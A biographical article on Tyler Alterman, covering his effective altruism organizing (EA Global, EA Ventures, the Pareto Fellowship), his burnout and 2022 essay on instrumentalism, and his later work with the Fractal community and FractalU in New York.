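# Tyler Alterman: effective altruism organizer and writer on EA culture and AI

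## Early work and organizing for effective altruism

Tyler Alterman is a writer and community organizer from New York. In the mid-2010s he helped build several institutions of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The most durable is EA Global, the movement's conference series. He burned out, withdrew, and later wrote about what he thought had gone wrong. More recently he has helped run an experimental school in New York and has written about a chatbot that claimed to be sentient. His path is interesting mainly because he criticizes a movement he once worked full time to build, and because other people kept records of the same projects, so readers can check his memory against those records.

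### The movement and its terms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement built on the idea of using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Its members compare causes and charities by how much good each dollar or hour of work does, and give money or choose careers accordingly. Some focus on global poverty and disease, some on the treatment of farmed animals, and some on threats to humanity as a whole.

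The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), founded in Oxford, runs much of the movement's shared infrastructure, including conferences, an online forum and support for local groups. Until 2016 it was a small umbrella for other projects. It then began running its own projects and had five chief executives or executive directors by 2019, a history it recounts in *Mistakes we've made*, a public list of its failings. Alterman was there around the start of that period. In *Stewardship*, CEA's present leaders, Robinson and Howie (2025), describe its job as looking after the EA community on a "principles-first" basis, which means promoting EA's way of reasoning ahead of any single cause.

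An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Standard examples include an engineered pandemic and the loss of human control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. EA members have long disagreed about how much weight such risks deserve. CEA acknowledges that its 2018 handbook gave AI far more attention than any other cause, and that for more than three years the reading list on the movement's main website left out global poverty, then the most popular cause among members. In *Three journeys for effective altruism*, a 2024 talk, CEA's chief executive expected AI safety to remain the most featured cause.

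### Design, cognitive science and The Think Tank

Alterman came to effective altruism from graphic design. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Communities of belief vs. communities of chemistry*, he recalls belonging to the Type Directors Club, a society for people obsessed with lettering, and looking for ideas in the city's signs. At the City University of New York he combined communications design with cognitive science. According to a 2013 student profile, Macaulay Honors College's *Spotlight*, he designed a successful campaign for the charity DonorsChoose.org, and an independent study of social influence then drew him toward research. At the time he planned to get a PhD and become a "public-minded professor."

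Alterman's podcast biography lists research at Yale and the University of Chicago. The Chicago work is easy to confirm. He worked in the psychologist Daniel Casasanto's laboratory, first at the New School for Social Research in New York and then at Chicago. His first organization grew out of that job.

The Think Tank, a neuroscience lab in a truck, began as Alterman's senior thesis project, according to DiSalvo's *Support The Think Tank*. Its model was an art project that put a small park inside a trailer. Casasanto thought the truck would take a lot of time and money, and he doubted that the people it reached in one city would differ much from his usual research subjects. Alterman crowdfunded about $10,000 on Indiegogo anyway. Casasanto changed his mind on a recruitment visit to Chicago, where he saw that the truck could bring science to students who rarely got near it, according to University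 of Chicago Magazine's *Brain wave*. When Chicago hired Casasanto, he fought to bring the project along, Alterman told Getting Smart in *The Think Tank*.

In Chicago the two men set up three programs. Street Science offered sidewalk talks and demonstrations, including a live cockroach that passers-by could steer with a smartphone. School Science was a five-week course at a charter school in Woodlawn, taught with an undergraduate club. The third program was meant to give a few students from that school paid placements in university laboratories for two summers. A university fund added $9,000 for a glowing fiberglass brain on the roof.

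Visitors could put on headsets that turn the brain's electrical signals into dots on a screen. "I don't think it actually teaches people that much," Alterman told Science News Explores in *Neuroscience on wheels comes to Chicago*, but he valued it for drawing in families who might not otherwise think about the brain. In its second year the project was visiting schools and giving demonstrations, though the van was still not fully equipped.

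### Finding EA and moving west

By his own account, Alterman found effective altruism in 2013. He was sitting in a zoo, wondering about animal sentience, when he began searching online for ways to make a difference. The search led him to the philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about distant suffering inspired much of the movement. On the podcast, he adds that he worked through every online university course on ethics he could find, settled on utilitarianism (the view that people should maximize total well-being), and looked for people who lived by it. A few weeks after finding them, he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they were most concentrated.

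The dates do not quite fit. He told Clearer Thinking that this search began after he left his cognitive science nonprofit, but in the spring of 2014 he was still in Chicago, planning The Think Tank's summer with Casasanto. The move probably came in 2014. He may have first read about EA in 2013, or he may be off by a year. If he moved in 2014, he did the work described below in less time than his account suggests.

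### EA Global

Alterman says that he and a friend created EA Global, and adds that it began as a smaller summit run by Leverage Research, a Bay Area organization that ran an eight-year program of exploratory psychology. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Leverage started the series as the EA Summit and handed it over to CEA in 2015, and CEA expanded it into EA Global. Alterman and his friend therefore built on an existing conference.

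The friend, called "Carrie Vaughn" in the podcast transcript, is almost certainly Kerry Vaughan, who led CEA's outreach team and worked on several of the same projects. Alterman remembers the planning as days of processing applications, emailing speakers and chasing vendors, with dance parties in between.

CEA admits that it offered no strong content on animal advocacy at the early conferences in 2015 and 2016, which left people who worked on that cause feeling unvalued. In 2016 it also publicly committed to a large event and sold few tickets because of problems with its email system. It then tried to fill the seats with fake deadlines and with emails sent in the names of people who had not vetted them. CEA now calls those messages dishonest and says that the staff involved have left. It does not name them, and nothing in its account connects Alterman to the emails.

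The EA Global series continued despite these difficulties. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2017) reported three EA Global conferences that year, and its 2026 staff list still includes an EA Global team. None of Alterman's other projects from these years has as clear a record of lasting.

### CEA's US branch and the student groups

Alterman was Director of Growth at CEA's US branch, which he says he helped create as an American version of the Oxford organization. He gives no dates for the post, but the projects he ran there suggest 2015 and 2016. CEA later said that its leaders had given the American staff little oversight and had not closely followed most of their work, and that different parts of the organization had been at odds.

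He also traveled between conferences and helped student groups get started, sleeping on the couches of members who knew only that he was part of the movement. He does not say how many groups he helped start. It is also unclear how much these groups, or EA student groups in general, achieved. *Red teaming CEA's community building work*, a long critical review published anonymously in 2022, quotes a community member's complaint that after some 13 years EA still had little strong evidence of what its local and student groups accomplish.

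### EA Ventures

EA Ventures was a matchmaking service between donors and new projects. CEA's outreach team launched it in February 2015 to test whether simply signaling that money was available would lead people to start new organizations. Founders applied, the team systematically evaluated their plans, and those who passed were to be introduced to donors. The website listed more than 20 funders. Alterman counts EA Ventures among the projects he cofounded, and Vaughan was one of his cofounders.

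By the end of 2015 it had received around 100 applications and moved about $100,000, including $19,000 to its first recipient, a project called EA Policy Analytics. That is little money for a project that took some of four staff members' time and effort from every applicant. The Centre for Effective Altruism's own timeline lists it under 2015 as a trial. It closed in 2016, but nobody told the community. *Red teaming CEA's community building work* could trace the first public acknowledgment only to a forum comment in February 2017. At least one applicant had heard privately a year earlier that there would be no funding for the foreseeable future.

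The reviewer blames the failure mainly on the lack of committed money. Vaughan replied in the comments that this had been no secret, since the launch announcement told donors they could decline any project. But he agreed that the lack of money was a big part of the problem, called the project a failure, and regretted not having closed it with a proper explanation. The reviewer responded that he or she had assumed at the time that at least some funding was in place. The announcement was accurate, but a hopeful applicant could still have read it and thought the funding was secured.

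Alterman calls EA Ventures the precursor to EA Funds, CEA's later platform for donors, but CEA presented a different program, EA Grants, as the successor to EA Ventures. Unlike EA Ventures, EA Grants had a budget secured in advance, with £500,000 for the first round.

### The Pareto Fellowship

Alterman founded the Pareto Fellowship with Peter Buckley. Records of the program mention him by name and are critical. In the summer of 2016, the fellowship gave promising students and people early in their careers about three months of training, with room and board in the Bay Area, followed by a project with a mentor. Nearly 500 people applied, several hundred reached the interview stage, and 18 became fellows. CEA, which sponsored the program, credited it with 14 or 15 "significant plan changes."

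The worst complaints concern the interviews. Two years later an applicant anonymously posted an account of an interview with Buckley and Alterman, based on notes from just after the call. According to the account, they began by asking what the applicant would do if Peter Singer made a great argument for something effective but socially unacceptable. They then spent about 25 minutes teaching "belief reporting," an introspective technique, and had the applicant try it by completing sentences. Next, the applicant had to say aloud, without stopping to think, what he or she felt would happen to humanity. This went on for perhaps half an hour, with no follow-up questions, before the call ended. The applicant felt "humiliated and manipulated." A second applicant confirmed the belief-reporting exercise and said the problem was that the interviewers were asking for vulnerability from people who were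 trying to impress them professionally.

The other main complaint was about Leverage's involvement. Leverage and its sister organization, Paradigm Academy, supplied the building and much of the teaching, and some fellows learned this only when they arrived and found they would be living in the Leverage house. Beth Barnes, one of the fellows, thought most of the group had found the program really useful in some ways and "weird and sketchy and maybe harmful" in others.

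CEA ended the fellowship after one summer. In its list of mistakes, it acknowledges the reports about the interviews and the surprise over Leverage, and says its leaders should have stepped in sooner. It adds that participants generally rated the Leverage and Paradigm content well. Vaughan, who by 2022 worked for Leverage, made the same point in reply to *Red teaming CEA's community building work*. He called belief reporting in an interview a bad idea but rejected the charge that the program was "culty." CEA promised a detailed review of the fellowship but never published it, and now considers it too late to be worth the effort. The ratings are weaker evidence because outsiders can't read them, and it is hard to know how freely the fellows answered. Alterman mentions the fellowship in his 2022 essay only in a list of things he built, and does not discuss the interviews.

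### Reducetarianism, Reserve and the link to Leverage

Reducetarianism is a campaign to persuade people to eat less meat without asking them to give it up. Alterman lists it among the projects he cofounded, but he names no partner and gives no dates or sums of money, so his part in it is the hardest to assess. His involvement also seems inconsistent with CEA's explanation that EA Global had little content on animals in 2015 and 2016 because the organizers were not themselves active in animal advocacy. His role in Reducetarianism may have been small or at another time, or CEA may have been referring to his colleagues.

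Reserve seems to have come last. Alterman calls it an "earn-to-give" startup, using EA's term for making money to donate it. He says he left mostly by failing to show up, and he did almost no work from 2018 to 2021.

His closest tie to Leverage came through Reserve. His essay at first said that Leverage had rented him a relatively low-cost room. He then corrected this to say that he was receiving a salary from Paradigm, a Leverage affiliate that incubated Reserve, and that part of the salary went toward renting a room. He also took part in a few of Leverage's experimental therapies. He still uses some of the techniques, but thinks the culture around them made his condition worse.

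Joint work with Leverage divided the staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has not worked with Leverage since 2018. Alterman broke only partly with EA. Commenting on the EA Forum as tyleralterman, he wrote that he still agreed with the broad philosophy but not with many of the movement's "cultural tendencies," and that he now thought of himself as an effective altruist who worked with the movement from outside. He said he planned to write up his critique soon.

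## Burnout and the 2022 essay on altruism and the good life

Alterman posted the critique, *Effective altruism in the garden of ends*, on August 31, 2022, a day before the deadline of the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest*. The contest offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement's ideas and work (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022, *Announcing a contest*). In forum comments that year, Alterman, posting as tyleralterman, asked which past critiques had changed EA and whether they had needed a prestigious champion. He also thought it was very hard to criticize EA in a way its members would find convincing.

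Alterman's essay received 292 points and 45 comments on the forum, and several readers wrote that they recognized their own lives in it. In October, the judges chose it from 341 entries for one of seven second prizes of $5,000 each. They liked the personal story and the thinking behind it but found many of the recommendations vague. The essay made Alterman a public critic of EA culture.

Alterman suspects that his experience is common among the "hardcore" members who end up in critical roles. He doubts that therapy and coaching are enough for such people, because their philosophy keeps them stuck. He offers no figures for this, and the readers who wrote in were the ones the essay had moved. Although the essay's argument is clear enough to check, he asks people to read it "somewhat impressionistically," since he worked on it for six months and then rushed the ending to make the deadline.

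### How leisure came to cost lives

By his own account, a satirical blog post by Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, finally persuaded Alterman to join EA. The post proposed replacing the dollar with a currency of dead children. Alexander had read that saving one child's life through charity cost between $650 and $1,000, which he rounded to $800. An $800 laptop would then cost one dead child, and a luxury doghouse with a plasma TV would cost 500. Alexander wanted people to notice opportunity costs, meaning what else their money could have done. He was not asking anyone to give up everything; he admitted to spending ten dead children on a trip around the world and said people had every right to spend their money as they liked.

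Alterman converted the price of saving a child's life into hours of his own time. He had little money but was good at networking, and he reckoned he could raise $800 in a couple of hours, about the length of a movie. By his reasoning, a child died if he watched a movie instead of fundraising, and he concluded that this made him a murderer. At $800 every two hours, one of his 14-hour working days could save seven children.

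The numbers were doubtful even then. *Some reservations about Singer's child-in-the-pond argument* quotes Alexander Berger, an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, who wrote in 2012 that he did not think even $1,600 given to an anti-malaria charity would save anywhere near one life. The EA Forum later carried the currency post as Alexander's *A Modest Proposal*, and a reader there put the 2021 cost of saving a life at about $5,000. At that price, the fundraising given up to watch the movie would cover about a sixth of the cost of saving a child. Alterman's calculation also assumes that the tenth hour of fundraising brings in as much as the first, and that the donors would otherwise have done nothing useful with the money.

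But better numbers would not have helped him much. Whatever the price of saving a life, every idle hour could still have gone toward saving some fraction of one, and the reasoning gives no point at which a person can stop. Another reader of the repost thought that very vivid opportunity costs could make normal spending feel "pathologically unacceptable," particularly to altruists. *Dead Child Currency*, a response on Jeff Kaufman's blog, accepted the idea only "to a limited extent." Alexander seems to have seen the danger too. When Alterman, then 24, asked him for a follow-up about the cost of time, Alexander declined and warned that nobody could be fully effective all the time "without going crazy."

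A belief about AI raised the stakes further, though it does not appear in the essay and Alterman described it only in 2024, on Clearer Thinking. He had believed that a friendly superintelligence, an AI far smarter than people and acting in their interest, could cure diseases and end food crises. Any delay in building it would then mean millions of lives lost, and far more if one counted the billions of years that might follow. He sums up his thinking at the time as "Minutes wasted could mean millions of lives lost." He sprinted up a steep hill every morning because that seemed the fastest way to get the exercise he needed for mental work.

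This could be true of *his* minutes only if his work brought the superintelligence closer, and it is hard to see how an hour spent on conference applications did that. The belief also fits poorly with a different AI danger the essay describes, in which somebody starts a system that maximizes economic output and it consumes the world. If that could happen, delay might save lives. Alterman doesn't reconcile the two ideas, but both made him feel that none of his time was his own.

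### Instrumentalism and burnout

Alterman calls this attitude instrumentalism, which means treating oneself and everything else only as a tool for some further goal. He would repeat to himself, "I am an instrument that serves the world." He gave up art, romance and old friends, and looked down on EA members who had not done the same. When his energy began to fail, he allowed himself some pleasures again, but only to restore it, which he compared on the podcast to refilling the health bar in a video game. He danced by a lake in Oakland while wondering how to dance usefully. If he played the card game Magic: The Gathering, he had to learn some principle of strategy that he could apply to his EA work.

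The things Alterman had once loved stopped restoring him, and he burned out and withdrew from the effective altruism movement for several years. When a reader asked whether poor health had also played a part, he answered that it had made things much worse but that the burnout came first.

### The argument of the essay

Looking back, Alterman blames a philosophical mistake. He had assumed that an outside authority obliged him to help without limit, and that he would become a bad person if he failed. When he looked for this authority, he couldn't find one. He did not believe in a god who commanded such help, and he found nothing in physics that required it. Society didn't seem to require it either, since many people thought EA was weird.

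To test this, he imagined giving up altruism and becoming a management consultant with a Ferrari who donated nothing. Nobody would punish him, he might even gain status, and his family would see more of him. He found it "unclear" whether a perfectly rational being would disapprove. He reasoned that rationality helps people pursue their ends, but he wanted to know where moral ends come from.

He then returned to Peter Singer's best-known thought experiment. Singer asks his students to imagine that on the way to class they pass a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy their clothes and make them miss the class. The students all say they have an obligation to rescue the child. Singer then argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people have the same obligation to a child in another country whose life they could save with a donation.

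Alterman took the obligation out. Suppose the universe had already declared him good, permanently, whatever he did. Would he still want to save the child? He would, and so would 96% of the 697 people who answered a similar question in his Twitter poll. He warns that the sample was biased and the wording imperfect. (By 2024 he remembered the figure as about 98%.)

Alterman decided that he had been using obligation as a "psychological whip" to make himself do something he already wanted to do. He began to restate moral claims as claims about what people wanted, so that "One is obligated to help others" meant either that somebody wanted him to help or that he wanted to. He wanted to help, but he also wanted to listen to music, see friends who had nothing to do with EA, and help a stranger carry a stroller down the subway stairs. He valued each of these for its own sake. His friend Jesper Östman,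 a philosopher, had told him that morality matters to us because we care about it, but that we also care deeply about other things, and a rational person should try to make all of them go well.

In the last step, Alterman explains why the fuel stage failed. He thinks an activity sustains people only if they give it a certain kind of attention, and that they can't give it that attention while using it for something else. He contrasts reading a favorite book for pleasure with reading it to get an A+. He says the dance breaks during the planning of EA Global nourished him because everyone took part wholeheartedly. Dancing only to get back to email would not have nourished him in the same way.

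He adds that people do better work when they value it for its own sake. Anna Salamon had argued to the rationality community, a network of people who try to reason better, that anyone who sought the truth solely to reduce existential risk would cut corners. She recommended "Rationality for rationality's sake…for x-risk's sake." Alterman also refers readers to the autobiography of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian. As a young man, Mill had based all his happiness on reforming the world. He became depressed when he realized that complete success would not make him happy, and he recovered convinced that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as their intellect.

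### How far the argument reaches

The claim about attention is the strongest part, and a utilitarian can accept all of it. If treating friendship as a means of sustaining one's work spoils both the friendship and the work, then even a person who cares only about impact should stop. The evidence is testimony from Alterman, Mill and some of the readers, which is thin but fairly consistent.

One reader pointed out that telling altruists to value other things for their own sake because it will make them better altruists has "the flavour of a trick," since the other things are still means. To be really free to pursue them, this reader wrote, people have to accept that they might end up doing less good. Another reader, Ronja, described reasoning with an inner "optimiser" and pointing out that its methods had failed even on its own terms. Alterman replied that the same kind of conversation had helped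 him too. That may be a good way out of a crisis, but it doesn't settle whether art or friendship is worth having when it reduces one's impact. To settle that, he needs the argument about obligation.

That argument is weaker. Alterman looks for the source of obligation mostly by looking for somebody who would enforce it. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, and they need not think that anyone enforces them. A promise can bind me even if nobody would ever find out that I broke it, so the lack of an enforcer doesn't show that there is no obligation. Alterman left open the case of the perfectly rational being, which comes closest to what philosophers who ground morality in reason have in mind. He was no firmer in 2024, when he said on the podcast that perhaps morality was somehow written into the universe, but that he didn't see much evidence for it.

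The poll has a similar problem. Nearly everybody wants to save a child who is drowning in front of them when the cost is small. Singer needs obligation to argue for helping a child far away, whom most people feel much less urge to help. For desire to replace obligation, people would have to want to help the distant child too, and Alterman did not ask his respondents whether they did.

A reader named Braxton noted that if morality is relevant only because we care about it, people who don't care seem to have no obligations. That seems to hold under Alterman's translation, and he could tell the 28 or so respondents who didn't answer yes only that other people want them to help.

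Losing the outside authority also doesn't make all of a person's ends equally important. Somebody could look inward, find no obligation, and still care about helping far more than about music. Alterman says he is not like this because he tried living for one end and it went very badly. He also tried to give up on helping and couldn't. That is good evidence about Alterman himself. His essay should persuade people who already doubt that moral truths exist and who find that they care about several things. A convinced moral realist can read it without having to change position. Alterman seems to know this, since he asked one critic whether they believed in moral realism. If they didn't, he suggested they read a post by Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, on the tension between rejecting moral realism and practicing effective altruism.

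### Objections from readers

Brad, another commenter, thought Alterman's original view was right. A person's own experiences matter, Brad wrote, but no more than anyone else's, so an impartial altruist will usually do more good by putting others first. In his view, other desires are "beasts" that altruists have to feed to keep going. Alterman replied that his wish to help was as much a beast as his wish to make art, because both came from the same values. He saw no strong philosophical grounds for ranking one below the other. He also doubted that severe sacrifice was necessary. A lone forager has to choose between finding food and building a shelter, but a member of a tribe does not, and he thought a better culture could similarly remove many of the conflicts between helping others and living well.

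Alterman and Brad agreed that they probably had a fundamental disagreement. Brad's complaint that Alterman gives his own experience a "superpriority" is overstated, since Alterman only refuses to put it last. But Alterman's reply doesn't refute impartiality. Two desires can have the same source and different aims, and wanting to help everyone equally means not counting one's own pleasures for more.

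Alterman took the objection about emergencies more seriously and did much to sharpen it himself. Braxton had asked how anyone could "waste" time on leisure activities after seeing how much suffering there is. Alterman answered that in normal times it makes no sense to say that eating matters more than sleeping, but that if the food supply failed, he would give up sleep to forage. He added that the world may always be in that condition. His "preliminary answer" was that a forager who never sleeps soon stops finding food, and that for roughly everyone he knew, letting EA crowd out the rest of life undermined their EA work in the long run. He then admitted that this view "often goes out the window" when he meets extreme suffering, as he had on the Berlin subway.

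This argument again appeals to effectiveness, since it recommends rest as a way to help for longer. It does not address cases where resting would reduce how much someone helps overall. A footnote in the essay partly concedes this, noting that people who expect a catastrophe soon might still be willing to burn out the most dedicated. Alterman told one reader that he did not share that expectation. In 2024 he argued that even ten years is too long to work oneself "like a dog." He also doubted that his younger self would have listened, just as an aid worker in a war zone would not listen to advice to take days off for movies.

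Braxton also relayed an argument from elsewhere on the forum that the impact of different choices seems to follow a power law, with a few options doing hundreds of times more good than the rest. Friendship and fun don't vary nearly as much. Anyone who adds these up on one scale must therefore either give friendship an enormous weight or base every decision on impact. Alterman's reply to Braxton addressed emergencies but not this argument.

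The essay contains the beginnings of an answer. Alterman compares ends to nutrients, which people need in different amounts and can only partly substitute for one another, so a huge surplus of one can't make up for the lack of another. But the body can use only so much vitamin C, whereas the hundredth child saved matters as much as the first. The comparison works well for the helper's needs but badly for what is owed to people who need help. I'd guess this is the objection most likely to trouble a committed utilitarian, and it needed a fuller reply.

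Some readers didn't recognize the movement he described. One, aged 42, had pledged to give away 10% of income and never felt pressure to give more. This reader recalled EA essays explaining that extreme self-sacrifice harms both the giver and the movement. Similar warnings were appearing the week Alterman posted. Rethink Priorities' *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (28 Aug − 3 Sep 22’)* (2022) includes one from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who thought wholehearted maximizing could push aside other important things and advised moderation. He believed EA was managing this well on the whole.

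Ronja's experience was closer to Alterman's. People in EA had asked why anyone would study anthropology purely out of interest, and had recommended self-care because it made one productive afterward. Both remarks imply that everything has to serve something else, though neither is a demand. *Non-utilitarian effective altruism*, another forum post, argues that the movement could reach more people if it were more openly pluralist about values. People may disagree because they knew different parts of EA. Someone who read the essays and gave 10% of their income could easily have missed what Alterman saw among full-time organizers.

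### What he thought in 2024

Alterman was milder about the movement on the podcast than in the essay, where he wrote of having "drunk the kool-aid of some pervasive cult." He still held to EA's core philosophy, called it a huge part of his life, and was still friends with dozens of effective altruists, but he no longer identified with the movement. He said that burnout first pulled him away, and that he came to doubt the movement's ideas only after he started to recover. He therefore diagnosed the "philosophical mistake" in hindsight, though the diagnosis could still be right.

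Alterman blamed his burnout partly on himself and partly on EA culture. He throws himself completely into whatever he takes up, as he had done earlier with graphic design, and he thought the philosophy had driven him more than social pressure had. If anything, the people around him had urged moderation. He remembered an article by Nate Soares, then head of the AI safety institute MIRI, saying that people might need to go to the movies to stay inspired for their work. But he also thought EA attracts people like him and trains them through unstated norms. People in his circles talked about "trying to save the world," and he thought that alone set the tone. The advice about movies was also a problem because it justified going to them only as a way to keep working.

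Greenberg asked how the younger Alterman would have answered all this. Alterman replied that his younger self would have said that everyone agrees suffering and death are bad, and that it makes no difference whether one says "want" or "should." Alterman largely accepted the point, but his answer would be that helping is not the only thing he cares about. This is a better argument than the essay's search for the source of obligation, because a person can notice that he also loves music without settling whether moral truths exist. The argument still leaves open how much his love of music should count relative to helping.

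Greenberg's own answer is a philosophy he calls valuism. He doesn't think there is an objectively right answer to what a person should do. He suggests that people work out their intrinsic values, the things they care about for their own sake, and act effectively to bring them about. His include reducing suffering, the happiness of the people he loves, and truth. The hard part is telling intrinsic values apart from something like money, which people want for what it buys but which can come to feel valuable in itself.

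Alterman said Greenberg had put the idea more elegantly than he had, and their views are similar. Greenberg keeps some of EA's practical spirit by asking people to pursue their values effectively, while Alterman worries more about whether people can enjoy something while they are using it. Neither offers a rule for conflicts between values, which Greenberg considers some of the trickiest things in life. Alterman pointed out that people get through a day of eating, resting and keeping cool without a spreadsheet. That is reasonable for a normal day, but it doesn't help much when two values compete for the same year of someone's life. In the essay, he had hoped that a community could make such conflicts rarer, an idea he called "fractal altruism."

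## Fractal University, community building and fiction

### Fractal altruism

Fractal altruism is Alterman's proposal that a community apply similar principles of effective help to the self, the neighbor and the world. He sketches it in the last part of *effective altruism in the garden of ends*, imagining a neighborhood of friends and families who support one another's ends. Help for new parents would develop alongside help for large charitable projects. Only some residents would work on such projects, and nobody would have to call themselves a fractal altruist.

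Alterman admits that this isn't new. Religious and ethnic communities have done something like it for centuries, and he found very similar ideas in Confucius. But he thinks secular idealists tend to join groups with a single focus, which meet only some of their needs. One reader wasn't sure that this described EA, since friendships that began there had led to shared houses, group meals and playing music together.

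Alterman doubts that a commune would work, because communes rarely last and are bad at correcting themselves. He suggests something closer to New York's Chinatown. Friends and relatives would gradually move to the same part of a city, with no shared ideology and perhaps nobody in charge. They would need a reason to come and stay, such as shared childcare or a new university that employs most of them. He would build his own version around young families, since he expects children to be the strongest reason for his friends, who move often, to settle down.

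Such a community would still have to choose how to spend its time. Alterman concedes that the effort behind a tango class could have gone into a local conference for entrepreneurs starting meat-substitute companies. He would try to combine the two, so that the class gets new dance partners and the visiting entrepreneurs get a fun way to bond. He also expects members to specialize. A group of grandparents might be ideal for running a daycare but unsuited to AI policy, so their time with the children would take nothing away from policy work.

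But the tango class and the conference help each other only during the few days of the conference. For the rest of the year, the tango teacher is still not organizing conferences, and Alterman gives no way to decide how to divide time between the two. Specialization works for the grandparents, who couldn't have done the policy work anyway, but it doesn't help a good policy researcher who would rather dance on Tuesday nights, which was roughly Alterman's own predicament. Holding a tango night so that entrepreneurs will bond also comes close to his old mistake of dancing in order to work better, though he could answer that people would come for the tango and that the bonding is a bonus. He expected trade-offs to remain a matter of "active research and debate," and hoped fractal altruists would become as good at dissolving them as effective altruists had become at finding the best charities.

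### Fractal

Fractal is a community of friends in New York who live near one another and start projects together. It began in 2021 with one apartment in Brooklyn's McKibbin lofts and a weekly dinner where guests gave five-minute talks. In *Fractal*, Priya Rose, writing as prigoose, says she and her husband Andrew organized it by announcing that they were staying in the neighborhood, inviting friends to every Sunday dinner, and putting up out-of-town friends for days or months until some of them signed leases in the building. By her count, which may be a few years old, the building had more than 60 residents, and people who met there had started eight more shared houses.

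Rose says gathering friends takes more coordination than money, since each friend pays their own rent. She adds that she and Andrew were software engineers with some savings. The plan depends on friends being able to pay New York rents, and a commenter asked how the group had made room for those who didn't work in tech.

FractalU, the community's school, names Alterman as one of its own founders but calls only the Roses founders of Fractal. The community shares the word "fractal" with his essay on fractal altruism, but it was already about a year old when he posted the essay. When he listed friends who were building something similar, he named The Neighborhood SF, The Neighborhood NYC and parts of The Embassy Network, but not Fractal. One reader who connected the two had found fractal altruism interesting and later joined a webinar launching other Fractal communities.

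Alterman also thanks an Andrew Roberts, among others, in the essay's acknowledgments for reviewing it or helping with its ideas. FIAT, the Fractal Institute for Arts & Technology, names Andrew Roberts as the founder of Fractal and lists the same past jobs for him that FractalU lists for Andrew Rose, so these are presumably all the same man. He and Alterman may well have influenced each other, but Alterman doesn't present the essay as a plan for Fractal, and the Roses' account of how Fractal began doesn't mention it.

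The two are still similar in spirit. According to Fractal, many members want to improve the city's creative and civic life, while "some are just here to live a well-rounded life." In an unsigned account of its methods, Fractal (2025) says that people first form friendships, which take about 100 hours of frequent meetings, and that founders then draw on those friends for advice, volunteers, cheap venues and first hires. The clearest difference from Alterman's proposal is the scale of the good works. He wanted a neighborhood to support global charity, while Fractal's best-known projects, a school, a co-working space, an AI program and a community-run living room, mainly serve New Yorkers. Its wider ambition is to give other cities a model to copy as a remedy for loneliness.

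### Fractal University

Fractal University, or FractalU, is a school for adults that meets mostly in people's homes. In *How to Start a School With Your Friends*, Priya Rose credits the idea to Andrew Rose. Several friends had been meeting weekly to work through an online AI course by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. People usually abandon such courses, but the group enjoyed it and kept coming back, and Andrew wondered why they weren't taking classes together all the time.

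One version of FractalU's *An improvised college in NYC* names Alterman and the two Roses as the founders. Another version adds Madhu Sriram, Daniel Golliher and Alicia Botero.

It is less clear whether he taught in the first semester. Priya Rose remembers four opening classes, including "Body, Mind, World," which Alterman taught with someone she calls Alicia, presumably Botero. But FractalU's *Announcing Fall 2023 Course Schedules* (2023) lists a class on the history and government of New York instead of "Body, Mind, World." The organizers may have added Alterman's class after the announcement, or Rose may be thinking of a later term. In the summer of 2024, he taught three of FractalU's 25 courses, each with a partner: a theater workshop, a course on the body, mind and relationships, and one called "How to Make Things Happen."

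The school started with about 50 students and had more than 200 in its second semester, spread over 18 classes. After five semesters, probably in the first half of 2025, Priya Rose counted 62 instructors and more than 100 classes. She gives the total number of students both as over 1,000 and as "thousands." The lower figure fits better, because second-semester classes averaged 11 or 12 students. At that size, 100 classes would have about 1,200 places, some of them filled by returning students.

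Rose calls FractalU "simply a coordination mechanism." It has no employees and is neither a company nor a registered charity, unlike the university Alterman had imagined as an anchor for a neighborhood. Three times a year, four volunteers send instructors a guide to writing a syllabus and a list of living rooms they can use for a small fee. The volunteers then advertise the semester. Instructors choose their own students, collect payment and handle the taxes. Classes often cost $30 to $300, on a sliding scale. Most instructors have ordinary day jobs, and many were students first.

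Any one of the four volunteers can approve a class. They prefer teachers they already know from classes and parties, because they think they can't learn enough about someone's competence and social skills from a form and a video call. This keeps the work light and the classes friendly, but it also makes strangers who would teach well unlikely to be accepted.

The school was still running in 2026, when it held a winter semester and then advertised a spring one. It still listed Alterman as a founder, though that doesn't show how much he does there now. Fractal says the coding bootcamp that FractalU promotes alongside its classes is on hiatus. According to Fractal Boston's *FBU Spring 2026 Courses* (2026), a Boston group inspired by FractalU reached its third semester that spring, with classes in dance studios and living rooms.

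### Communities of belief and of chemistry

FractalU's preference for people its volunteers already know fits a distinction Alterman drew on Clearer Thinking in 2024 between communities of belief and communities of chemistry. The first form around something their members can state, such as a religion, a cause or a profession, while the second form because people like being around one another. People in a community of chemistry may share an ethos, but he thinks that once they write it down and rally around it, they start serving it and pay less attention to each other.

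One of his reasons is that shared beliefs and activities don't always last. When he gave up graphic design, most of his friendships from the Type Directors Club faded. He also enjoys singing in churches, and at one service he got on well with the woman next to him but worried that she would lose interest if he told her he wasn't Christian. He hadn't told her, so the story is weak evidence of how churches treat non-Christians.

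He also thinks a shared belief supports a narrower range of help than friendship does. A fellow effective altruist in Finland might lend him a couch, as many did when he traveled for the movement, but it would be strange to tell that host about trouble with a girlfriend. Friends agree about many things they would struggle to name. He compares their bond to a web of ropes and a shared belief to a single rope, which can support a lot but is the only thing holding the relationship together.

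If enough people read a persuasive essay, they can start sharing money and coordinating almost at once. Alterman suspects that much of the drama in popular movements comes from building things faster than people learn to trust one another. By contrast, the community of chemistry he belonged to in 2024 took about a year of bringing different friends together. At first everyone knew everyone else through him. Gradually they made friends with each other, and the group no longer needed him to connect them.

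Greenberg said that two people he gets on with are more likely to get on with each other, but that this is far from guaranteed. He asked whether a whole community could really have chemistry with itself. Alterman said it could not, because this kind of trust extends through only a few links, so the boyfriend of a friend's friend may not want him on the couch. He thought communities of belief had a real advantage in this respect, and he hoped they would continue to flourish. Greenberg warned that any community of reasonable size includes a few bad actors, whom others may trust simply because they are fellow members.

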